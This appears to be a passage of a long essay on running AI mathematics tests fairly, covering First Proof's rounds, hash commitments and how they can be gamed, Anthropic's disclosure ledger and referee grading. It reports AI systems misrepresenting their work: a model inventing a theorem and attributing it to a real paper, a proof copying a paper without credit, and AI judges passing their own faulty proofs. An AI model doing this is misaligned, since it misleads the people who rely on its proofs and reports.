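They describe questions 3 and 10 only as "AI-solved", in quotation marks, and "under audit". A solution to question 10 would be no surprise, because it had already been solved in the organisers' own trials. Question 3 would be more interesting, because neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind claimed to have solved it. Most of the messages the three researchers describe contain no mathematics, and a script could have sent them. But the researchers also decided when to send each one, and they were reading the proofs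 all week, so they presumably noticed things that affected those decisions.

| Who ran it | System | Human involvement | Questions claimed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof's organisers | ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think | One prompt per run and no replies | None | 9 and 10 correct |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model, during training | Suggested strategies, requests based on expert feedback, choice of best attempt | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, then without 2 | About five correct after expert review |
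| Google DeepMind | Aletheia on two versions of Gemini | None while generating, then a choice between two answers | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Most experts accepted all six, with two of seven against 8 |
| Armstrong, Kempe and Munos | Several models with many agents | Repeated prompting and requests for checks | 3 and 10 | Under audit |

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the same totals for the two companies, about five for OpenAI and six for Aletheia. If all eleven proofs are correct, the companies solved eight of the ten questions between them, all but 1 and 3. Without the disputed proof of question 8, they solved seven. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu says AI systems had solved between six and eight, and notes that there was no official grading. Combining several teams' successes is a poor way to measure any one system, and a mathematician with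 a single subscription would have had a result closer to the organisers' two.

### The doubtful proofs

Much of what circulated during the week was wrong. Scientific American described the vast majority of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense", and reported that experts began to question several credible-looking proofs almost as soon as the answers were out. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not an organiser, wrote in an essay quoted by Panidapu that the correct solutions were mixed in with "an enormous amount of garbage". He called a few of the solutions "arguably semi-autonomous".

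Litt had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models, and the organisers found two in their trials. During the open period, he had told Scientific American that a system able to solve all ten problems would be very useful to a professional mathematician. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had recently used AI to solve one of Erdős's problems, was "somewhat disappointed", but Armstrong had heard from colleagues who were shocked that the systems could solve any research questions at all. Abouzaid said that the correct solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics".

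These reactions came within hours of the release, when Scientific American judged that outside entries had not done much better than the organisers' trials. This was too early to judge, because DeepMind had not yet published its proofs and experts needed days to check the others. When Scientific American later published *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, and DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to have six. An organiser who expects press interest should announce a date for a first verdict, perhaps two weeks after the release, and give no score before then.

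Wrong proofs also take up the time of the few people able to check them. A solver can generate a ten-page argument in an hour, but a specialist may need a day to find the false step. Kolda, who handles problem cases as vice president for publications at a mathematical society, worries about people passing on AI text without checking it this slowly. In an open test, the organiser could limit each team to one answer per question and ask teams to state who has read the proof and how carefully. This would make careless posting embarrassing, though it would not stop mistakes.

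### The community experiment of June 2026

The organisers made the formal test private but kept public experiments. Abouzaid and colleagues scheduled a community experiment for 17 June, starting with two problems whose solutions would be released a week later. The problems came from the same pool as the ten in the formal second round, so an expert had already read the human solutions. After each release, participants were to discuss their systems and proofs on a public forum hosted by the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics.

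The organisers said in advance that they would not formally verify autonomy or correctness. In the first round they had said only that participants should ideally share a transcript. In June they asked for a complete transcript and a record of the resources used.

Following this modest request would have supplied most of what was missing from OpenAI's entry. But a solver could satisfy it by submitting the transcript of one successful run and leaving out nine failed ones, so the organisers should also have asked for the number of attempts. Solvers could also ignore the request without consequence. The organisers could have listed proofs without transcripts separately, as results of unknown origin, which would have taken no extra work.

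Small batches suit this kind of experiment. With two problems at a time, specialists can read most of the entries before the next problems appear, and the organisers can change their instructions if the first transcripts are unusable. In February all ten questions were due at once, and the experts had to sort through everything in the same few days.

### Why the organisers could not verify autonomy

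In Scientific American, Lauren Williams asked how anyone could tell the human share of a proof from the machine's once people had taken part. Nobody could enforce the first round's rule against mathematical help, and the rule was less clear than it looked.

Feng and colleagues raised two unsettled cases. In the first, a human reviewer asks the system to clarify a technical point, and the system makes its argument more rigorous. Such requests are routine when journals review human work, and they thought the proof could still count as autonomous if the full transcript is public and contains no human mathematics. But they conceded that on questions this hard, only an expert knows which point to ask about. In the second, a human expert chooses the best of many attempts. They read the rules as allowing this, even though it could give a "huge performance advantage" unrelated to the system's ability.

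Clearer rules would help with both cases, but a solver can still break them in private and keep the evidence out of the transcript. If the solver used a public model, outsiders can test the claim by sending the model the same prompts and seeing whether it returns similar proofs. They could not do this for OpenAI's unreleased model. DeepMind published Aletheia's raw prompts and outputs, which is much better than a summary, but outsiders would need the agent itself to repeat the runs.

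To check whether staff helped a system, an organiser could ask to watch it attempt some of the questions again. Suppose a company claims its system solved six questions, and its staff secretly helped with three of them. If the organiser picks two of the six at random, there is an 80% chance that at least one is a question the staff helped with. A failed rerun would not prove cheating, because a system that honestly solves a question in one attempt out of five will fail a single rerun 80% of the time. Five reruns would produce at least one success 67% of the time. The organiser therefore needs to watch repeated runs of each chosen question before the release, while the system still cannot look up the answer.

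The organisers took a more thorough approach in their second round. According to the same blog post, their rules allowed the AI systems only one shot at each question, because the organisers had no "objective way to assess the contribution" of an AI system to a joint solution. They also ran all the tests themselves, so they would know every prompt and human action. Abouzaid and colleagues call the autonomy of the systems in that round "near-guaranteed". An examiner can't promise much more than that when the models run on the companies' own servers.

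This excludes the kind of work that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which a person keeps sending the model back to check its proof. But a harness can do much of that work without a mathematician. It can ask for new strategies, have one model check another's proof and decide when to stop, provided that its developers finish it before they see the questions. The human contribution is then the same for every question, and anyone can read it in the code.

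## How solvers can prove they had their answer in time

Solvers who post a proof before the release give it to every rival whose system can search the web, but those who wait until afterwards may be suspected of copying the official answer. To avoid both problems, solvers can use the organiser's tool and publish a salted hash of their answer before the release, then the answer itself afterwards.

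1. The solver puts all their answers in one file, with a salt and the names of the people and AI systems involved.
2. They calculate the file's hash and post it publicly under their own name before the release.
3. After the release, they publish the file unchanged, by a date that the rules set.
4. Readers hash the file and compare the result with the posted string. Referees grade this file and ignore anything the solver wrote later.

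Solvers have to put their names inside the file they hash. Otherwise a rival could post the same hash, wait for the solver to reveal the file, and claim to have had the same answer. The file can also include a hash of the full transcript, so that the solver can release the transcript a few days later without anyone being able to alter it unnoticed.

A matching hash proves that the file existed when the hash was published. It doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the answer, since a mathematician could have worked it out by hand and hashed it the same way. It also doesn't show how many attempts the solver needed, or whether a friend of the question's author leaked the proof.

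### OpenAI's First Proof entry

OpenAI shared its attempts at the first-round questions at 12:00 am Pacific Time on 14 February, one minute after the deadline. Nobody can read ten unfamiliar proofs and write their own versions in a minute, so OpenAI can hardly have copied from the released files. But this argument depends on an upload time that few people witnessed. A hash of the attempts posted a day earlier is better evidence, because anyone can save a copy of it before the official answers come out. OpenAI's account of its entry does not mention one.

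OpenAI later added an appendix to the document with its proofs, so the original file's hash would not match the current version's. A solver who commits to a file should keep the original online beside any revised version.

Google DeepMind's team e-mailed its proofs to the organisers, who could see that the proofs were on time, but everyone else has to take the organisers' word for it.

### Covering every possible answer

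A test with ten yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer patterns. A solver who knows nothing about the subject can write a short script that puts each pattern in its own file, adds a different salt to each, and posts all 1,024 hashes from several accounts. When the official answers come out, exactly one file has all ten right. The solver reveals that file and never mentions the others. The date is genuine and the hash matches, so the solver appears to have known all ten answers in advance. The salts prevent anyone from working out what the other 1,023 files contained.

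A cheat who wants only a good score needs far fewer hashes. Two hashes, one of a file with ten yeses and one of a file with ten noes, guarantee at least five correct answers. Guaranteeing nine takes at most 128. A Hamming code gives 16 answer patterns for seven questions, chosen so that every possible pattern differs from one of the 16 in at most one place. Combining each of them with all eight patterns for the other three questions gives 16 × 8 = 128 files, one of which has at most one mistake.

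This cheat may need only one post, because a hash tree lets a single published line cover all 1,024 files. The solver can then reveal any one file and prove it was included by adding ten more hashes. Limiting each solver to one hash therefore doesn't prevent the cheat unless the hash must come from a single file that the solver publishes in full.

Committing to every possible answer and later opening only the correct one works less well when the answers are proofs, since nobody can list every possible five-page argument. But a solver could commit to both a proof and a disproof of a statement, then open whichever agrees with the official answer. A solver with five doubtful proofs could commit to all of them and use the official solution to find out which is sound.

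### One registered entry, and a duty to open it

The remedy is to allow each registered solver one commitment, publish a list of all commitments, and require solvers to open them. All three rules are needed. Without registration, one person can enter 1,024 times. Without a public list, a solver can post many hashes in obscure places and later reveal only the successful one. If solvers don't have to open their commitments, readers can see how many there were but not how many failed. The organiser can enforce this last rule by counting an unopened commitment as wrong on every question.

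Even if everybody follows the rules, somebody may score well by luck. If a hundred solvers each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is a 9% chance that at least one gets all ten right. The list lets readers see how many people tried, so they can judge how impressive the best score is.

The Ramanujan Challenge came close to such a list. Ramanujan Machine's public table of submissions has about 160 entries. One name appears 26 times and another 24 times, although there were only ten problems. The table does not show which problem each file answers or whether it replaces an earlier one, so readers cannot tell a careful correction from another guess. A better rule would let solvers replace their entry and count only the last one before the deadline, but still require them to reveal the earlier ones.

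Some entrants gave only initials, and one called themselves "11". Unless the organiser checks identities, one person can enter under several names. Even with checks, a company could enter through its employees, but it would need their cooperation, and any of them might reveal the arrangement.

The Ramanujan Challenge's entrants submitted the actual files, so they could not hide their failures from the organisers. The public might not see those failures, depending on what the organisers publish. Ramanujan Machine promised to report which submissions it accepted, which were partial, and which AI systems the entrants used. Also listing the rejected submissions would take little extra work.

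The deadline was 23:59 UTC on 1 August. Twelve files arrived in the last ten minutes, and another came in at 00:01:49 on 2 August, just under three minutes late. That delay hardly matters when the solutions come out later, but it would matter if they came out at the deadline. An organiser who uses timed encryption should close the list an hour or so before the answers become readable.

### Anthropic's sealed software flaws

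Companies can also use hashes to support claims they cannot yet demonstrate. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The developers of the affected software had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so publishing the rest would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead printed about fifteen hashes of reports and attack programs. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the developers.

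The hashes come from SHA-3, another standard family of hash functions. They are slightly shorter than SHA-256 hashes, but finding two documents with the same hash would still take about 2¹¹² attempts.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a closed hash proves little, since the files "could be empty". Until Anthropic opens a hash, an outsider can check only that the hash has not changed. All the hashes in the post were still closed in May. For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, the promised 135 days ended by 20 August.

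Anthropic has since set up a much larger public ledger. According to Anthropic (2026), it contained 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to developers and knew of fixes for 629. The ledger uses longer hashes than the April post, so readers cannot match the two sets by comparing them. They can check the April hashes only against the original documents.

| Stage | What Anthropic publishes | What an outsider can check |
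|---|---|---|
| Before the developers know | Hash and commitment date | That the hash stays the same |
| After the report to the developers | Also the discovery date, severity ratings and status | Whether Anthropic keeps to its publication deadline |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the project, the type of flaw and usually the committed document | That the document matches the hash, and that the developers confirm the flaw |
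| If Anthropic withdraws the entry before opening it | Hash and commitment date, struck through | Only that an entry existed |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers can check an opened entry by downloading the document, calculating its hash and comparing it with the one in the ledger. Anthropic specifies the order of the fields, the spacing and the character encoding so that exporting the same text twice doesn't produce different hashes. The document includes a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can publish the report without publishing the program.

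Anthropic has opened some of the ledger's hashes, but it started slowly. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted 27 published findings about three weeks after the launch, the same number as on the first day. Ten others had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and were still closed. A flaw that Anthropic had described publicly in April was missing altogether. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about such flaws, but anyone could have repeated his count.

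By November the missing flaw was in the ledger, and Anthropic had published the details of about a hundred findings with public security notices. The headline figures do not include the number of hashes opened or overdue, which a reader would need to judge whether Anthropic is keeping its promise.

One problem is that the deadline is vague. Garrity points out that under one part of Anthropic's policy, details come out after 90 days or after a fix, whichever comes first, but under another, Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a fix. The policy also allows extensions. Some flexibility is reasonable when publishing too early could endanger users. A test of AI systems doesn't carry that risk, so its organiser should set one date for opening every commitment.

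The commitment dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. This matters when two parties find the same flaw. Garrity noticed several fixes that seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and mentions a flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and supplied the fix for well before Anthropic reported it. To settle who was first, an outsider would need a dated copy of the ledger saved by someone other than Anthropic. Anthropic prints a checksum with each dated version, so a reader who has kept an old checksum can at least detect changes to that version.

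The number of hashes is not a reliable count of discoveries either. Anthropic says three of its November totals were lower than in October, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. It keeps withdrawn and duplicate hashes in the list and marks them, which is good practice. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing what was hashed, outsiders cannot tell whether it was a duplicate, a corrected report or a mistake.

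The best evidence comes from the software's developers, because they can confirm that a flaw is real and have no obvious reason to favor Anthropic. Outside security firms that Anthropic engaged also confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to the developers without this check. The hashes and the developers' confirmations can't establish how much of the work the model did alone, so that part of the claim depends on Anthropic's account of its procedure.

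### Checking an answer that stays secret

So far, readers can check a solver's answer only once the official one is public, but a 2026 arrangement for the Kryptos puzzle confirms a correct answer without publishing it. Kryptos, a sculpture by Jim Sanborn, has stood at CIA headquarters since 1990 and carries four encrypted passages. Codebreakers have solved all but the fourth, known as K4. The investment firm Paradigm became the keeper of the answer after Sanborn put his archive up for auction, and decided not to learn it.

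Paradigm needed a computer that would use a secret on request without revealing it, because an ordinary hash would not have worked well. Without a salt, anyone could have tested guesses against the hash. A secret salt would have prevented that, but then even someone with the right answer could not have checked it.

Paradigm's *Project Kryptos* describes a way to check submitted solutions. Sanborn typed the answer into a new laptop, which calculated the answer's SHA-256 hash and sent only the hash to a Google service that stores cryptographic keys. The service combined the hash with a secret key to produce a keyed fingerprint, known as an HMAC. Paradigm then wiped the laptop. When someone submits a solution, the system can process it the same way and compare the fingerprints.

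Nobody can check guesses against the fingerprint on their own computer, because calculating a matching fingerprint requires Google's key. Every guess has to go through Paradigm's website, which charges $1 each time, so a million guesses would cost $1 million.

The arrangement still relies on Sanborn, Paradigm and Google. Sanborn had to type the answer correctly, since one wrong letter would make the system reject every correct solution. Paradigm has to be honest about the software on the laptop, about wiping it, and about the verdicts its website gives. It presumably controls the account that uses the key, in which case it could test its own guesses without paying the fee. Google has to keep the key safe, and if it lost the key, nobody could check an answer.

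An organiser could offer the same check during the open period, so that solvers know at once whether they are right. This works only for short answers, because two correct proofs almost never have the same wording and would give different fingerprints. The check also helps people who are guessing. A yes-or-no question would cost at most $1 to settle, and a three-digit answer at most $1,000, which a large company could easily afford. Registered solvers should therefore get a fixed number of checks, perhaps one per question, and the organiser should publish how many each solver used.

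## Opening the answers and grading the attempts

On the release date the organiser publishes the key, and any reader can check in minutes whether the official answers match the ones encrypted at the start. Grading the solvers' answers takes far longer. In First Proof's second round, 30 referees needed two days to grade 39 proofs.

### Checking the file

A reader needs the encrypted file saved on the first day, the hash that the organiser printed with the questions, and the key.

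1. Open the saved file with the key. It should contain the answers and the salt.
2. Join the salt and the answer file in the order that the rules give, and calculate the hash of the result. On most Linux computers, `cat salt answers.pdf | sha256sum` does both.
3. Compare all 64 characters with the hash in the first version of the preprint.

A reader who saved nothing can borrow the file from someone who did, since an altered answer would not match the printed hash.

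A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as an invisible line break that a text editor added after the salt, or a download that stopped early. But if several readers get the same wrong hash from separate copies, the organiser should have a short, fixed time, perhaps two days, to produce a file that matches. If the organiser fails, graders should ignore the official answer. They should also exclude any question whose answer is a number or a "yes" from everybody's score, because the organiser might have picked the answer after seeing the entries. A question that asks for a proof can stay, since referees can check a solver's proof without the official one.

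A match does not mean the answer is right, and *A Proof of the Third and Cubic Borwein Conjectures* (2026) includes the same warning about the SHA-256 hashes of its supporting files.

### When the official answer is wrong

Solvers will often be the first to notice a faulty official answer. If the answers are numbers, the warning sign is several unrelated entrants giving the same "wrong" value, because independent mistakes usually differ. Systems built on the same model can share a mistake, so agreement is a reason to recheck the official answer but doesn't prove it wrong.

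Once an expert other than the author has confirmed the error, the organiser should leave the sealed file unchanged, publish a dated correction beside it, and re-mark every entry on that question, since re-marking only the entry of the solver who complained would be unfair. Suppose two solvers each scored six out of ten, but the first matched a faulty official answer and the second gave the true value. The correction lowers the first score to five and raises the second to seven. Publishing the scores from before and after the correction lets readers see how much depended on one answer.

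Some questions ask for a proof of a statement that turns out to be false. A solver who refuted the statement should get the credit, and anyone who claimed to prove it should get none. If a question is worded so badly that no answer can be right, the organiser should drop it and score everybody on the remaining nine.

An official answer can also be correct but incomplete. Milojević and Sudakov's answer in the second round, for example, proved their inequality only for probabilities *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, gave counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for fractions such as 2/7 and 2/9. Anyone grading this attempt by comparing it with the official answer would have failed it, but all three referees recommended minor revisions, which counts as a pass, and thought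 part of the result was new.

The organisers could have marked this pass as partial. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that a later harness also passed this problem with a partial answer, but its developers did the grading. They count ten passes out of ten, although only nine are full solutions.

### What a computer can mark

A computer can grade a numerical answer in a fraction of a second, and the quality of the writing doesn't affect the grade. The grading program has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, and it gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound argument.

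A formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Ten mathematical results from OpenAI's Astra model came with Lean proofs, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the checker's yes-or-no verdict removes the need to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem.

A mismatch between a problem and its Lean translation is easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem that assumes *n* − 5 is negative for a natural number *n* would therefore apply to no numbers, and any conclusion could be proved. The platform in *Continual Graph Memory* checks translations for a changed domain, an added assumption, a missing case and a weakened conclusion. It also checks for placeholders, because a Lean file can compile with some steps left unproved.

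The organiser can avoid most of this by publishing a formal version of each question at the start. Solvers then have to prove exactly that statement, and marking takes minutes. If the question author also formalises the official proof, a faulty proof is very unlikely to get into the sealed file. But someone first has to write all the definitions in Lean. Sucharit Sarkar's problem in the second round concerned an object that he and his co-authors had only just defined, so no existing library could have contained its definition.

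### Why written proofs need experts

Two correct proofs of the same statement can be very different. The ninth problem of the second round asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a collection of objects that each coefficient counts. Three systems each found a different collection, none matching the one in the official solution, and the referees passed all three. On the fifth problem, about a randomly fluctuating system, ProofCouncil used the main technical tool differently from the question authors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

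Wrong proofs can also look right to anyone outside the field. On the same problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows negligible exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. After the first round, Daniel Litt had already told Scientific American that models cite a real result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

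Other AI systems would be much cheaper as referees, but they accept too much. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs and found that the AI judges systematically gave higher marks. Systems are especially lenient with their own work. In one experiment in *Continual Graph Memory*, the AI agents that wrote the intermediate results also reviewed them, and rejected 3 out of 831. A separate AI checker then examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The developers did not choose the 206 entirely at random, so the true share of faulty results may be higher or lower than one in ten.

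A separate checker can miss errors too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after the checking tool OSVerify found a major error. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify also found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed internal review, although their main conclusions survived. These examples include only errors that OSVerify caught, so we can't tell from them how often it misses errors.

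Using several AI judges is only a partial remedy. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which used AI judges to mark attempts at 82 unsolved problems, acknowledges that the judges may share errors and that their agreement does not measure how often they are wrong. It recommends that experts check a sample, including answers that every judge accepted. An organiser with many entries could use AI judges to find specific errors, which a human can confirm quickly, but let only experts accept an entry.

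### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers wanted the first round to be a nimble experiment without formal grading, but they found some solutions nearly impossible to check. Nobody was assigned to settle disputes, such as the one over how many of OpenAI's proofs were correct.

For the second round, the organisers confirmed three referees for each of the ten problems. They met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026. The four organisers, acting as editors, replaced the names of the AI systems with random animal names such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot. Two or three referees then read each proof, giving the most weight to correctness. They also commented on the novelty of the ideas, the writing and the citations. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgements. The editors read the reports and gave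 each proof one of four ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly save | 19 |

The top two ratings counted as a pass. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors said revisions were minor if the referee was confident that any mathematician with the right background could fix the error, so that nobody would need to check the correction. The editors also told referees to give a correct and comprehensible proof at least a rating of minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

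The editors published the referees' reports, and *Continual Graph Memory* lists the recommendations beside the final decisions. The referees all agreed on whether to pass or fail 38 of the 39 proofs. This is reassuring, though they worked in the same building and talked to each other, so their judgements were not fully independent.

The referees made about a hundred recommendations in all, three to four each. At that pace, an open test in which a hundred entrants each submit ten proofs would take about 1,500 days of expert work. First Proof paid its referees, and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the job "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). An organiser who cannot afford this could grade a random sample of each entrant's proofs, provided entrants commit to all of them before learning which will be graded.

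### Two decisions in doubt

Referees split between pass and fail on only one proof, the UCLA harness's answer to Sarkar's problem. Sarkar had asked whether the object he defined is contractible, which roughly means that it can shrink to a point without tearing. The harness correctly answered no and gave a counterexample. One referee recommended major revisions and the other two recommended minor ones.

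The proof was far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took the word to mean a condition in Sarkar's question, and on that reading the mathematics was correct. They agreed that the text would not meet publication standards, and they said this about no other correct proof. The editors settled on minor revisions because their rule about correct proofs required it. This seems right for a test of mathematical ability, but the pass depends on the referees' generous guess about what "admissible" meant.

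ProofCouncil's answer to the eighth problem caused a longer debate. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang had asked whether a rule that reverses the order of one family of objects extends to a larger family. A crucial step relied on a "fact" from the literature, but one of the two cited works proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. After spending a lot of time on the missing step, the referees thought the claim was probably true but agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

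Two of the referees recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection. The editors rejected the proof, against the majority. Both ratings are fails, so the decision did not change ProofCouncil's score. The editors' definitions call for major revisions when a flaw takes significant work to repair, and for rejection when nobody can clearly save the strategy. This case was borderline because the referees believed in the strategy but had no proof that it worked.

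### Why the best system scored "six or seven"

Howlett wrote on the day of the results that the best system, ProofCouncil, had solved six or seven of the ten problems. He explained that some answers were on the edge of the "somewhat murky" threshold for minor revisions. ProofCouncil received six passes in the editors' published decisions, and Castelvecchi reported the same figure two days after the results.

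Howlett's explanation fits another of his figures better. He gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "four to five", and the editors passed five of its answers. In one of them, an answer to Richard Schwartz's problem about Möbius bands, the system credited a result to the wrong source. The referees considered whether this should lower the rating and decided it was easy enough to fix.

None of ProofCouncil's failures was such an answer, because no referee recommended a pass for any of them. The seventh more likely comes from the sixth problem, for which ProofCouncil produced nothing because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which ProofCouncil was built on, solved that problem. Abouzaid and colleagues noted that ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem, and thought it would plausibly have received the top rating on this one.

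They left the entry blank instead of awarding the pass, and a blank does not count towards the score. This was right, because a test should record what a system did. Organisers could avoid the ambiguity by announcing in advance whether a system may run again after a server failure.

### Three marks instead of one

The second round used a single rating to cover qualities that readers might want to know separately. ProofCouncil's answer to Schwartz's problem followed his published paper line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected a human's paper for this immediately. The answer was still rated "minor revisions", the same as a proof with a small mathematical slip.

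In the third round, in October 2026, about thirty referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (the quality of the writing) and attribution (credit to earlier work). They again graded without knowing which system had written each solution. According to *Continual Graph Memory*, correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and solutions scoring at least 0.5 counted as correct.

The separate scores revealed weaknesses that a single rating would have hidden. First Proof reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, had seven solutions with adequate citations. It solved nine problems, but a third of its answers had a negative average score for exposition.

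### Marks below zero

The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. The second round had offered no such encouragement. On Larry Guth's problem, ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, and deduced the answer from it. The editors rejected both attempts.

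Suppose a correct answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one costs 1, and no answer scores 0. If a system has a probability *p* of being right, its expected mark for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

This is positive only if *p* is above one half, so the system should stay silent on anything it is more likely to get wrong than right. For example, a system might face ten problems of three kinds:

| Problems | Chance of a correct answer | Expected correct answers | Expected marks for answering |
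|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 3.6 | +3.2 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | −2.4 |

If the AI system answers every problem, it can expect 5.6 correct answers and 1.2 marks. If it skips the last four, it can expect only 4.8 correct answers but 3.6 marks. A mathematician would probably prefer the second approach, which produces about one wrong proof instead of four or five.

To benefit, a system has to estimate its own chances accurately. If it estimates a 60% chance on a problem and the true figure is 40%, it will answer and lose 0.2 marks on average. Negative marking therefore also tests whether a system can tell its good proofs from its bad ones.

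If a wrong answer loses *w* marks, a system should answer only if *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). With a penalty of one third of a mark, that threshold is 25%. For questions with *k* possible answers, a penalty of 1/(*k* − 1) gives blind guessing an average score of zero. That penalty is a full mark for yes-or-no questions and a third of a mark for questions with four options.

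Siege, a harness from Anthropic, was the only system to withhold answers in the third round. It answered five of the ten problems and solved three. Part of the reason the others didn't withhold answers may be that First Proof's headline counted the problems each system solved ("up to 9/10"), and leaving a problem unanswered can't raise that number. A company that cares mostly about the headline should let its system answer everything. If organisers want the penalty to matter, they should lead with the net mark, or at least print the number of wrong answers next to the number of right ones.

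The grading scheme should also allow for honest partial answers. A system that proves half of a result and states exactly where its proof stops is more useful to a mathematician than one that returns nothing, so it should not lose marks. The organiser could let systems label answers as partial and guarantee that accurately labelled ones score at least zero.

### Referees and question authors

First Proof also asked the question authors to suggest qualified referees for the AI proofs, and needed several rounds of invitations to find three for each problem. The authors' quick opinions helped the editors decide whether to assign a proof two referees or three.

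A referee who is a friend of the author may want the author's problem to look hard, and at least one referee seems to have been the author. Abouzaid and colleagues quote a referee "whose identity can be deduced from the review" of the UCLA harness's answer to Schwartz's problem. The referee found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the papers cited, and the missing paper was Schwartz's. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so Schwartz seems to have passed an answer that copied his ideas without credit. Organisers should not depend on authors being this fair. They could choose at least one referee who is not on the author's list and let authors answer questions without giving a verdict. Publishing every report, as First Proof did, lets other experts look for bias.

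The official solution can influence referees as well. Comments in the second-round reports compare several AI proofs with the human one, so at least some referees had read it. Reading it helps referees find gaps, because they know where the hard step is. But it can also make them stricter with a proof that takes another route and more forgiving of one that resembles the official solution, since they can fill in a missing step without noticing.

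One report contains a hint of the second effect. The referees listed a missed link to a famous conjecture as a weakness of ProofCouncil's answer to Milojević and Sudakov's problem. That link was the main idea of the official solution, but ProofCouncil's results did not need it. The referees still passed the answer, and ProofCouncil's unusual proof on the fifth problem received the top rating. Both outcomes suggest that unfamiliar methods did not count against a system. Leniency towards familiar proofs would be harder to detect, because a step that a referee filled in unconsciously would not appear in the report.

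Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to make their own judgements but mention no rule about when to read the official solution. Each referee could write down a verdict before reading it, then record any change of mind. In a commit-then-reveal test the answers are public by the time most grading begins, so the organiser would have to trust referees not to read them early.

The organisers could also give the human solution its own animal name and mix it with the AI proofs, for referees who have not seen it. This would show whether referees hold AI proofs to a stricter standard, and would give the human authors a real score instead of an automatic ten out of ten. Referees might still be able to tell which proof is human, though. They complained that the AI proofs on two geometric problems had no figures, and one singled out the phrase "it structurally mandates" as especially unnatural.

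## When the organisers run the AI systems themselves

A referee can judge whether a proof is correct, but not whether a person helped write it or how many attempts failed first. In First Proof's first round, only the solvers had this information. According to Scientific American, the companies' internal efforts that month also vastly outperformed their public models, so mathematicians learned little from the results about the public ones.

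For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues decided to run every system themselves and to accept only systems that the public could use. They kept the questions private until they published the results on 10 June 2026. If they had published the questions first, a team could have adjusted its system to them, and the organisers would again have had to take the team's word that no person had contributed any mathematics.

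The organisers kept an open period only for the community experiment. Teams that the formal rules excluded could still take part in it, and a misleading entry could not affect the formal scores.

This arrangement removed one safeguard. In a commit-then-reveal test, readers have the questions before anyone reports a result. In June they received the questions, answers and scores on the same day, so they had to trust that the organisers had not written an eleventh question and dropped it after seeing how the systems did. The organisers could have ruled this out by posting a salted hash of the questions, answers and authors' statements before the first run, which would not have revealed anything to the entrants. Abouzaid and colleagues mention no such hash.

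### How the second round worked

The organisers announced the round on 14 March and gave interested teams a month to get in touch. A system had to meet five conditions:

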